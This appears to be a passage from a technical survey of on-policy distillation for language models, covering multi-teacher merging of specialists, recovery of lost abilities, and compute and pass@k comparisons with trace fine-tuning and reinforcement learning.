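The Qwen team starts with teacher-written text because it gives a small model basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes, which the on-policy phase then builds on. Thinking Machines gives the more general reason that fine-tuning on a teacher's text can teach a student tokens it would almost never have chosen, which reverse KL does poorly, as described earlier. If a student checks its work in one answer out of 1,000, a batch of 256 rollouts has a 77% chance of containing no such check.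 The teacher then has no example of checking to grade.

The Qwen team describes the on-policy phase in three sentences and doesn't give the direction of the KL divergence, the number of prompts or which teacher each student had. The team compared this phase with reinforcement learning, starting both from a model already trained on teacher outputs. Distillation scored higher and took less computing time. This comparison is an ablation of the second phase, but it doesn't test the order of the phases, because both runs began after the first phase.

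### Why merge specialists?

Training a model to be better at one skill often makes it worse at another. Developers can train on all the tasks together and try to find a good balance, or train a separate specialist for each area and merge them afterwards. They can merge the specialists by averaging their weights or by fine-tuning a new model on text from all of them.

A third use is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single student answers prompts from every area, and the specialist for each area grades the tokens of the answers in that area. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) both use this method. The newer *Micius-Flash* (2026) applies it to a model for engineering work.

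Z.ai (*GLM-5*, 2026) and NVIDIA (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026) use almost the same on-policy distillation procedure to recover abilities lost during a long series of training stages.

| Report | Teachers | Place in the pipeline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Specialists trained by RL in areas such as search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety; also fine-tuned models and the student itself | Last of three stages | Sampled-token score, by default with an outcome reward added |
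| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists, each trained by fine-tuning and then GRPO | After specialist training, replacing a mixed RL stage | Reverse KL over the full vocabulary |
| *Micius-Flash* | Four specialists | After supervised fine-tuning | Forward KL over the teacher's top 32 tokens, plus one category for the rest |
| *GLM-5* | The final models from earlier fine-tuning and RL stages | Last stage, after general RL | Sampled-token score |
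| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Three models descended from the same fine-tuned model | Between multi-domain RL and RL from human feedback | Sampled-token score |

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also places KAT-Coder-V2 in this group of models, whose developers trained specialists and then unified them.

### MiMo-V2-Flash: how much of each specialist survives?

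Xiaomi's researchers report good results, but these don't support their claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance "across all domains". For each of 12 benchmarks, they published the student's scores before and after distillation and the best teacher's score. The table below shows seven of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
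|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (contest mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
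| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On the six benchmarks where the best teacher was a specialist trained by reinforcement learning, including the first four rows here, the student scored within a point of that teacher or above it. On BrowseComp, the best teacher was a fine-tuned model, and the student closed only about a third of the gap. The student nearly caught up with its teacher on fixing real software, which also takes many steps, so the length of the task can't be the whole explanation. On creative writing, no teacher was better than the student, and distillation lowered its score by 3.9 points.

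Song and Zheng conclude from other multi-teacher studies that a student trained by good specialists doesn't automatically gain all their strengths. The BrowseComp result is a clear example.

The table also can't show how much of the improvement came from the teachers. Xiaomi's default training adds an outcome reward to the teacher's score, so some of the gains may have come from a checker. The team compares its method with other post-training approaches only in mathematics and programming, where the student did well, and not in the areas where it did badly. The team also suggests a cycle in which the merged student goes back into specialist training and produces better teachers for the next student, but presents this as something the method allows, not something it has demonstrated.

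Xiaomi kept the method for MiMo-V2.5, a later model that also processes images. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the model's training ends with multi-teacher distillation, and one of the teachers is a frozen copy of the student. At first, the copy and the student give every token the same probability, so the copy's scores are all zero. Once training on other prompts has changed the student's behaviour, the copy's scores push it back toward its old behaviour on the prompts the copy scores, much like the penalty for drifting from a reference model in reinforcement learning.

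### DeepSeek-V4: more than ten teachers and the full vocabulary

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI kept most of its previous pipeline but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. It first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. Because V4 has three modes, from quick answers to very long reasoning, it also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length penalties and context limits.

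DeepSeek-AI writes the loss as a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, with $p$ for the student, $q_i$ for teacher $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight:

$$L = \sum_i w_i \, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q_i)$$

If all the teachers graded the same text, this loss would train the student toward a compromise between them. Suppose a mathematics specialist starts its answer with a derivation 90% of the time and with code 10% of the time, and a programming specialist does the reverse. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the student starts with each 50% of the time, which matches neither teacher. DeepSeek-AI says the student instead learns from the specialist relevant to the task. Its software also sorts training samples by teacher, which suggests each sample has only one teacher.

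V4's developers rejected the sampled-token score that most of the other pipelines use. They say it makes gradients noisy and often destabilizes training, whereas comparing the student and teachers over the full vocabulary gives steadier gradients and copies the teachers more faithfully. The full-vocabulary comparison requires more storage, and with more than ten teachers, even saving the logits to disk is impractical.

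The developers save each teacher's last hidden state instead. This is the list of numbers, typically several thousand long, from which a model computes its logits in one final step. The software repeats that step when it needs the logits. Because the samples are sorted by teacher, the software loads each teacher's final layer only once per small batch and keeps only one in the GPU's memory at a time.

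Interruptions can also bias which rollouts reach the teachers. DeepSeek-AI's cluster can interrupt a job to make room for a more urgent one. If the software restarted interrupted answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to survive, and the student would learn to write shorter ones. For example, if an answer has a 10% chance of being interrupted in every 1,000 tokens, 90% of 1,000-token answers finish on the first attempt, but only 35% of 10,000-token answers do. To avoid this, the software records every token as the student writes it and resumes from the last one.

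DeepSeek-AI says that, in practice, distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with averaging weights or mixed reinforcement learning. In its account of the method, the company doesn't report scores for the stage that distillation replaced. Replacing an established stage in such a large model is some evidence that distillation worked for the company, but it isn't an ablation.

### Micius-Flash: keeping track of the remaining tokens

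Micius-Flash's loss is a compromise between the two other kinds. With $S$ for the teacher's top 32 tokens, and $m_q$ and $m_p$ for the total probability that the teacher and the student give them, it is

$$\sum_{v \in S} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + (1 - m_q) \log \frac{1 - m_q}{1 - m_p}$$

The second part treats all other tokens as a single category, which fixes the weakness of rescaling. In the earlier example, the teacher gave its top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the student gave them 0.2 and 0.1, and the rescaled loss was zero. With the extra category, the loss is 0.6 log 3 + 0.3 log 3 + 0.1 log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79, because the student puts far too much probability outside the top two.

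Xiaomi, DeepSeek-AI and the developers of Micius-Flash each chose a different loss for almost the same purpose. Their models, teachers and tasks also differ, so the results can't show which loss is best.

### GLM-5: carrying abilities to the end of training

Z.ai runs its training stages in sequence instead of in parallel. GLM-5 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for acting as an agent, and then for general quality and style. Each stage can weaken what the model learned earlier, so Z.ai finishes with what it calls on-policy cross-stage distillation. The final models from earlier stages become the teachers, and the prompts come from each teacher's training data.

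The student probably starts from the last of these models. If so, the scores that teacher gives start at zero and it acts as an anchor, like the frozen copy in MiMo-V2.5, while the earlier teachers restore skills that have weakened.

Z.ai replaces GRPO's advantage with the sampled-token score and reduces the group size from 32 answers per prompt to one, which leaves room for 1,024 prompts in a batch.

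This set-up still has one flaw. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same model. Z.ai takes the teacher's probabilities from the generation program and the student's from the training program, so even a student identical to its teacher would get scores slightly above or below zero. The company plans to compute both sets of probabilities in the training program.

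Z.ai claims that the final stage quickly recovers earlier skills and effectively limits their loss. It gives no scores from before and after the stage, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: recovery in the middle of the pipeline

NVIDIA's developers put distillation in the middle of the post-training pipeline because they had seen specific abilities decline. Some training with verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its math performance, while training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions.

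The three teachers correspond to these problems. The mathematics teacher is the model after supervised fine-tuning but before any reinforcement learning. The teacher for human preferences is that same model after further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The third is a checkpoint taken after the first two reinforcement learning stages, which covered instruction following, tool use and science questions. All three share the student's vocabulary, so the tokenization mismatches described earlier don't arise.

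The text-generating and training programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, so NVIDIA drops any sampled token for which one probability is more than twice the other. Training usually converges in 40 to 50 steps. The first steps produced much larger gradients than later ones, so NVIDIA starts with a tenth of the normal learning rate and raises it over 30 steps. It began with four answers to each of 128 prompts, and later found that one answer to each of 512 prompts was slightly more stable and gave similar results.

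NVIDIA published direct comparisons with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. One used Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts.

| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RL from human feedback | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL from human feedback | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

In the other comparison, which covered only mathematics, GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 91.0 in 25 steps, and distillation reached 92.0 within 30 steps. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that distillation works better.

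The Arena-Hard result is stronger and supports NVIDIA's claim that distillation needs fewer steps. But one of the teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the 52 steps don't include its training. The result suggests that copying an existing specialist is faster than training on human preferences again.

NVIDIA added the distillation stage to restore balance between abilities, but neither comparison tests whether it did. A test would require a second version of the whole pipeline without distillation, or at least scores in all the areas from before and after the stage. Four more stages of reinforcement learning follow, and any of them could disturb the balance again.

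### Restoring behaviour after training on company documents

Thinking Machines tested recovery in a smaller and more transparent experiment. The company wanted an internal assistant that knew its documents and still followed instructions well. It started with the post-trained Qwen3-8B. It measured knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction following with the IF-eval benchmark.

Fine-tuning on the documents alone taught the model a lot about the company but ruined much of its behaviour. To limit the damage, Thinking Machines mixed in chat data, which it made by having the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from the Tulu 3 dataset. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for distillation, again on Tulu 3 prompts.

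| Model | Questions on company documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored four of the six points that the mixed model had lost on IF-eval. No mixture of documents and chat data had kept the original score, and neither had chat data alone. With LoRA, which limits how much fine-tuning can change a model, the model learned less about the documents and still forgot some of its behaviour.

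The rise from 36% to 41% on company questions is more surprising, because the teacher scored only 18% on them and the prompts had nothing to do with the documents. Thinking Machines describes it as positive transfer from chat skills to knowledge. Most likely, the student had already learned some of these facts but became better at interpreting the questions and answering clearly.

The choice of prompts was probably important. Suppose a question about the documents has a project name as its answer, and the student gives the right name a probability of 0.6 while the original model, which was not trained on that name, gives it 0.001. The student's correct answer would score log(0.001/0.6), or −6.4, and training on many such questions would erase the new knowledge. These names rarely come up on general chat prompts.

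This before-and-after test is useful and its result is clear, but it covers one model and one set of documents. Thinking Machines didn't report what distillation does for the model trained only on documents, which had fallen to 45% and had much more to recover. It also didn't compare distillation with reinforcement learning on instructions, the usual way to train this behaviour.

### Why can fine-tuning on a model's own answers do harm?

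The chat data in this experiment came from the model itself, but training on such data can still lower a model's performance. Thinking Machines found this when it had Qwen3-32B answer Tulu 3 prompts at a temperature of 1 and fine-tuned it on the unfiltered answers. The model's IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. Lowering the learning rate over the course of training kept the score from falling indefinitely, but it didn't recover.

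They suggest this may happen because the answers match the model's probabilities only on average. Any finite batch differs slightly from those probabilities, so the first update changes the model slightly. After that, the answers come from an earlier version of the model, so the training is off-policy and errors can accumulate.

On-policy distillation doesn't have the same problem. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and a batch contains ten samples from it. About three times in four, the split isn't exactly five to five. If it is six to four, supervised fine-tuning pushes the first token's logit up by 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, although the model's probabilities were already correct. In on-policy distillation from an identical teacher, every sampled token scores log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, so the update is zero for any split, not just on average. If the student drifts, training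 on the teacher's scores for its new outputs pushes it back towards its original behaviour.

The experiment measured the drop in the score, but the explanation for it is still a hypothesis. If sampling noise is the cause, larger batches should reduce the damage, but the experiment didn't vary batch size separately. In the thinking mode fusion stage, the Qwen team also fine-tuned Qwen3 on its own filtered answers to protect its reasoning. Thinking Machines' results suggest that such data reduces forgetting without fully preventing it.

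## How much does it cost compared with trace fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

On-policy distillation is much cheaper than reinforcement learning or further trace fine-tuning when a good teacher already exists. Most published estimates make it around 10 to 30 times cheaper. These estimates leave out the cost of training the teacher, so a developer who has to train one to produce a single student may save nothing.

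### Where the compute goes

Researchers often measure training compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rules of thumb. Running a model over a text takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Training on the text takes about 6, because the software must also calculate how to change each weight. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token requires the following amounts of compute, in billions of FLOPs.

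| | Trace SFT | GRPO | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher writing | 64, or 0 if the traces exist | 0 | 0 |
| Student writing | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Teacher scoring | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Student updates | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 112, or 48 | 64 | 128 |

Training programs often recompute the student's log-probabilities before the update, so *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) counts two student forward passes per rollout. Counting this way would add another 16 to the distillation column, and to the GRPO column if GRPO's software also recomputes the log-probabilities.

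On-policy distillation costs twice as much per token as GRPO and almost three times as much as SFT on existing traces. If it is cheaper overall, that is because it needs far fewer tokens.

The teacher's share of the compute grows with its size. In *PowerOPD* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher needs 254.8 trillion FLOPs to score one batch. The 0.6-billion-parameter student needs 30.6 trillion for a forward pass, so about 92 trillion for an update. *PowerOPD* estimates that scoring only the sampled tokens cuts the compute for a distillation update by 13.9%, because the teacher doesn't compute logits for the other tokens. This estimate looks optimistic, since the softmax needs every logit to compute any one token's probability.

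Counting FLOPs also exaggerates scoring's share of the running time. The teacher scores all the tokens of an answer in parallel, whereas the student writes them one after another and leaves much of the hardware idle. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student's writing accounts for about 16% of the FLOPs by the rules above but took 74% of the time.

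### Qwen3's comparison from one checkpoint

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains the best-known comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on teacher outputs and trained it further with each method separately, using only mathematics and programming prompts.

| | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
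|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours and scored higher on all five benchmarks. At equal accuracy the saving was probably more than ten times, because the distilled model would have passed 67.6 on its way to 74.4. (The team also compared pass@64, which the next section covers.)

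This is strong evidence that distillation was the better choice for the Qwen team, but it comes from one run of each method on one model. The team doesn't say whether reinforcement learning had stopped improving the model, and a better reinforcement learning recipe might have needed fewer hours. The 1,800 hours also exclude the teacher's training, which included reinforcement learning.

### From 60% to 70% on AIME 2024

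Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the saving and measured it in FLOPs. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared how many FLOPs two methods needed to reach 70%.

| | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs | Total | Compared with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trace SFT, traces already exist | 0 | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | About 9 times |
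| More trace SFT, teacher has to write them | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ | About 30 times |
| On-policy distillation | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 1 |

When the traces already exist, Thinking Machines estimates a saving of about 18 times in GPU hours, because scoring runs in parallel. Dividing $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ by the student's $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ alone also gives 18, so the estimate leaves out the compute used for scoring and is probably a little high.

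Distillation took about 150 steps, with 77,000 prompts and four answers to each. Applying the rules of thumb to the student's FLOPs gives roughly 4,000 tokens per answer, compared with roughly 20,000 per trace for SFT if the student saw each trace once. Distillation therefore used about a fifth as many texts, each about a fifth as long, or about 1/25 as many tokens. Each token took almost three times as much compute, so distillation used about a ninth as much compute overall.

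The trace SFT figure is the least reliable in the table because Thinking Machines extrapolated it. The company saw accuracy rise by a steady amount each time the number of prompts grew by a given factor, and estimated that reaching 70% would take 2 million prompts, which implies a gain of ten points per fivefold increase. If each fivefold increase added eight points instead, the student would need about 3 million prompts and the saving would be about 15 times rather than 9. A gain of twelve points would reduce the saving to about 6 times. Thinking Machines considers its estimate optimistic for trace SFT because accuracy could stall before 70%.

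The table's figure for the teacher's compute is also hypothetical. Thinking Machines counted the FLOPs of Qwen3-32B, but the run used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it gave slightly better results. With the smaller teacher's FLOPs, distillation would use about 15 times less compute than fine-tuning on existing traces, so the table understates the saving. But Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the base model being trained, and it scores 76.0% on AIME 2024 according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, so a developer who already has it doesn't need a student that reaches 70%.

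The comparison also begins at the 60% checkpoint. The $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs are four times the compute used to train the student on the first 400,000 prompts, so they cover only the additional 1.6 million. If the compute for the checkpoint is included in both routes, distillation uses about 3.4 times less compute when the traces already exist and about 4.4 times less when the teacher has to generate them.

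Thinking Machines had no reinforcement learning run of its own to compare. It estimated that Qwen's 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning would cost about the same as training on 2 million traces, given some assumptions about the training software.

### Copying a model trained with reinforcement learning

In another experiment, the company ran both methods itself. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Both runs used LoRA of the same size. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final AIME score, and distillation matched that score in fewer than 10.

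Thinking Machines describes this as 7 to 10 times fewer steps and puts the total compute saving at 50 to 100 times. The rest of the saving comes from using less compute per step. In reinforcement learning, the student has to train on answers about as long as those in the test, because it loses reward when it runs out of space. Distillation also works on unfinished answers, and it can use smaller batches because its feedback is less noisy.

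This was close to the easiest case for distillation because the student and teacher began as the same model. Thinking Machines needed a much larger batch when the student started further from its teacher, as in the experiment from 60% to 70%.

The company attributes the difference to reinforcement learning using most of its compute to search for strategies that work. Once a strategy has been found, a student can learn it directly, without the intermediate attempts. This seems right, and it shows why the 50 to 100 times figure is easy to misread. The experiment measures how much less compute it takes to copy a skill than to discover it.

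### Who pays for the teacher?

Reinforcement learning had to train the teacher before distillation could copy it. If that training took 100 units, distillation took another 1 or 2. A developer who wanted only one model would have used 101 or 102 units to get roughly the equivalent of the teacher, which took 100.

The answer changes when several students share a teacher. If training the teacher costs $C$, distilling each student costs $c$ and training each student with reinforcement learning costs $R$, then distilling $n$ students is cheaper when

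$$C + nc < nR, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{C}{R - c}$$

As an example, suppose the teacher costs 100,000 GPU hours, an invented figure, and each student costs what Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model did.

| Number of students | Distillation, including the teacher | Reinforcement learning for each student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,800 | 17,920 |
| 6 | 110,800 | 107,520 |
| 7 | 112,600 | 125,440 |
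| 50 | 190,000 | 896,000 |

Distillation costs less than reinforcement learning once there are seven students to train, and its cost approaches one tenth of reinforcement learning's as the number of students grows. It would become cheaper with fewer students if reinforcement learning had to match the distilled model's accuracy.

Whether a developer should count the cost of training the teacher depends on why the teacher exists. The Qwen team released its two flagship models as products, so they would probably have existed anyway. An outside developer who downloads an open model pays nothing for the teacher's training. In these cases, the 10 to 30 times figure applies.

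When a pipeline merges specialists into one student, the total should include the compute used to train the specialists, because developers train them mainly to produce that student. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), distillation added 5.2% to the FLOPs used to train two specialists with GRPO, and 8.0% when there were four. The specialists therefore accounted for more than 90% of the total compute. That total should be compared with the compute needed to train one model with GRPO on all the areas together.

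A developer can also save money by training a smaller teacher. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* that training several specialists at the student's own size is expensive. They used a 4-billion-parameter mathematics specialist, trained for 500 steps with GRPO, to teach an 8-billion-parameter student for 100 steps. By the rules of thumb, each token of that GRPO training costs half as much as it would with the larger model. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average on four sets of contest problems from 17.0 to 46.5, close to the specialist's 48.8. They didn't train the larger model with GRPO, so the accuracy and cost of doing that are unknown.

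### How many bits does an answer teach?

Thinking Machines also explains the speed of distillation in terms of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the reward is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50% and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. A teacher scores every token, so the information can grow with the length of the answer. Reinforcement learning provides $O(1)$ bits per episode (one attempt), while distillation provides $O(N)$ bits for an answer of $N$ tokens.

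The argument is right that distillation needs fewer attempts, but it overestimates the difference. For a 4,000-token answer, it implies thousands of times fewer, whereas Thinking Machines measured 7 to 10 times fewer steps. One reason is that the student and teacher already agree on most tokens, so the scores for those tokens carry very little information. Another is that some scores reflect the teacher's wording or style, while a checker's single bit depends only on whether the answer is right.

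A student also can't use all the information it gets. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 1, 4, 16 or about 17,000 mathematics prompts and tracked the average gap between its log-probabilities and the teacher's. Between steps 30 and 300, the gap shrank by 78% to 84% in all four runs, and each update closed a smaller share of what was left than the one before. More prompts didn't speed this up. They conclude that the pace depends on how quickly the student can absorb feedback, which the number of bits per episode doesn't measure.

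### Training on a single prompt

Distillation needs very few prompts. In a variation on its copying experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on one randomly chosen calculus problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step. The student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. In reinforcement learning, repeated training on one problem often teaches the model to memorise the final answer. In distillation, the teacher scores every step of the reasoning, so the student learns more from each new attempt.

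Fu, He and colleagues ran a longer test, averaging accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. After 300 steps, training on one prompt had produced 87% of the gain from the full dataset, but by step 1,000 the proportion had fallen to 72%. Sixteen varied prompts matched the full dataset after 300 steps. A prompt that the student never solved worked as well as one it always solved. GRPO could not learn from the unsolved prompt, because a group of wrong answers gives no feedback.

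To find out why training on one prompt is so effective, they sorted the prefixes from full-data training into 200 clusters by the teacher's internal representations. Answers to a single prompt covered 71.5% of the clusters, and answers to 16 prompts covered 98.9%. The student evidently learns general reasoning patterns that appear in answers to almost any mathematics problem.

They also ran GRPO on the same single prompt. Over 1,000 steps, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as GRPO did, and it stayed ahead when they compared runs with the same number of generated tokens. GRPO's feedback weakened once the student could solve the problem on nearly every attempt.

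Using fewer prompts mainly saves the work of collecting them. The student still has to generate just as many answers, which takes most of the running time. Fu, He and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on a fixed set of 64 answers generated at the start, but the gains stopped after about 200 steps. General chat prompts, or a template that contained no problem and only started the student's reasoning, matched the accuracy of real mathematics prompts with a third to a half as many generated tokens.

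### Step times and partial rollouts

Stopping rollouts early is the most direct way to reduce how much text the model generates. GRPO can't easily do this because its checker needs a final answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the average time per training step with complete and partial rollouts to find out how much time their random-stopping method, STOPD, saves.

| | Tokens per answer | Student writing | Student update | Other | Total time |
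|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, complete | 9,516 | 697 s | 189 s | 56 s | 941 s |
| Mathematics, partial | 6,255 | 358 s | 119 s | 36 s | 513 s |
| Programming, complete | 6,587 | 383 s | 142 s | 41 s | 566 s |
| Programming, partial | 3,444 | 158 s | 78 s | 24 s | 260 s |
| Instruction following, complete | 710 | 54 s | 36 s | 14 s | 104 s |
| Instruction following, partial | 533 | 39 s | 29 s | 12 s | 80 s |

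In mathematics, the student wrote 34% fewer tokens, but the time spent writing fell by more, to about half. The last tokens of a long answer are the slowest to produce because the model has to read stored results for all the earlier tokens. These results also take up GPU memory, so the GPU can generate more answers at once when they are shorter. Overall, training steps were 1.8 times as fast in mathematics, 2.2 times in programming and 1.3 times in instruction following, where answers were already short. With a 30-billion-parameter student and a 235-billion-parameter teacher, mathematics steps were 1.5 times as fast.

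The software can matter even more. Patiño and colleagues found that their program was generating the student's answers one at a time. Generating 64 answers together cut the time from 80.4 seconds to 1.9. The "40x faster" in their title refers to this kind of improvement over their own earlier software, not to distillation's cost relative to reinforcement learning.

Distillation runs aren't always shorter than reinforcement learning runs. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), distillation runs took about 16 hours on average and reinforcement learning runs about 14. Run time alone doesn't show which method is more efficient, since that also depends on the accuracy each one reaches. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines the two methods. After an initial period, its training steps were faster than those of plain reinforcement learning, despite the extra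 teacher, because the student had picked up the teacher's more concise reasoning and was writing shorter answers.

### Have other researchers reproduced the savings?

The method is easy to reproduce. Less than two weeks after Thinking Machines' post, Tang (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*, described an implementation in another reinforcement learning library that required no changes to the core library. It used Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Anyone repeating Thinking Machines' experiments on its training service now has to use newer models, because the company has retired the originals and moved its recipes to Qwen3.5-9B.

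The savings are harder to reproduce, because researchers also have to run the alternative. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), which distils between different model families, estimates that on-policy distillation needed $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs to reach an AIME 2024 score that would have taken trace SFT $1.17 \times 10^{21}$. That is about 24 times less compute, or about 12 times less if the traces already exist, close to Thinking Machines' 30 and 9. But the trace SFT figure is again an extrapolation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

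The most systematic comparison with reinforcement learning is *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, which gives both methods the same training FLOPs and varies the data difficulty, model sizes, subject and loss. Distillation from a larger teacher falls short of GRPO in some of these settings. Qwen's tenfold saving is therefore a result for one well-matched teacher and student, and it may not carry over to other models.

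## Does it widen the range of problems a student can solve?

On-policy distillation sometimes widens the range of problems a student can solve. It usually raises pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Given hundreds of attempts per problem, some students solve more problems after distillation and others solve fewer. The outcome depends on the student, the teacher and the divergence, and researchers can't yet predict it well.

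### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The question comes from a dispute about RLVR. Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Training raised pass@1, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write. Distillation from a stronger model, however, could widen the range of problems a model can solve.

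The distilled models in that comparison learned from text their teacher wrote, so the result applies to trace SFT. It doesn't show whether on-policy distillation also extends coverage.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues dispute the conclusion about RLVR in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that reinforcement learning does extend coverage if it runs for much longer. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), by Fang Wu and colleagues, models solved some new problems after RLVR but generally lost the ability to solve a larger number. *MATH-Beyond* (2026) is a benchmark designed to test whether reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems that its base model doesn't solve in a fixed number of attempts.

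Pass@k is also an imperfect measure at large k, because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess like this, but a base model's high pass@1,024 can still include problems it doesn't know how to solve. Coverage is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts, because a language model gives every text some probability and so would eventually write a correct answer to every problem.

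### Qwen3: one more problem on each test

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives pass@64 for the comparison in the previous section, in which the Qwen team trained the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint with each method.

| Pass@64 | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |

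Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by more than 12 points on both tests and left pass@64 unchanged, which is close to what Yue and colleagues would predict. Distillation raised both measures. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) cite this result as part of their evidence that distillation expands what a student can do.

This is weak evidence, because each test has 30 problems and each gain is a single problem. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will fail all 64 attempts 36% of the time, so the number of solved problems can easily change by one through chance. The starting checkpoint had also already been trained on teacher outputs, so the comparison shows what on-policy distillation added to trace SFT, but not whether more trace SFT would have added as much.

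### Eight pairs and up to 1,024 attempts

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*. They measured eight student-teacher pairs before and after distillation, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics and factual questions and 128 or 512 in programming. The mathematics problems came from AMC 2023, an easier contest than AIME, and from AIME 2024 to 2026. The students answered the factual questions without a search tool.

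| Subject | Student | Teacher | Pass@K before | Pass@K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on mathematics | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 59.5 |
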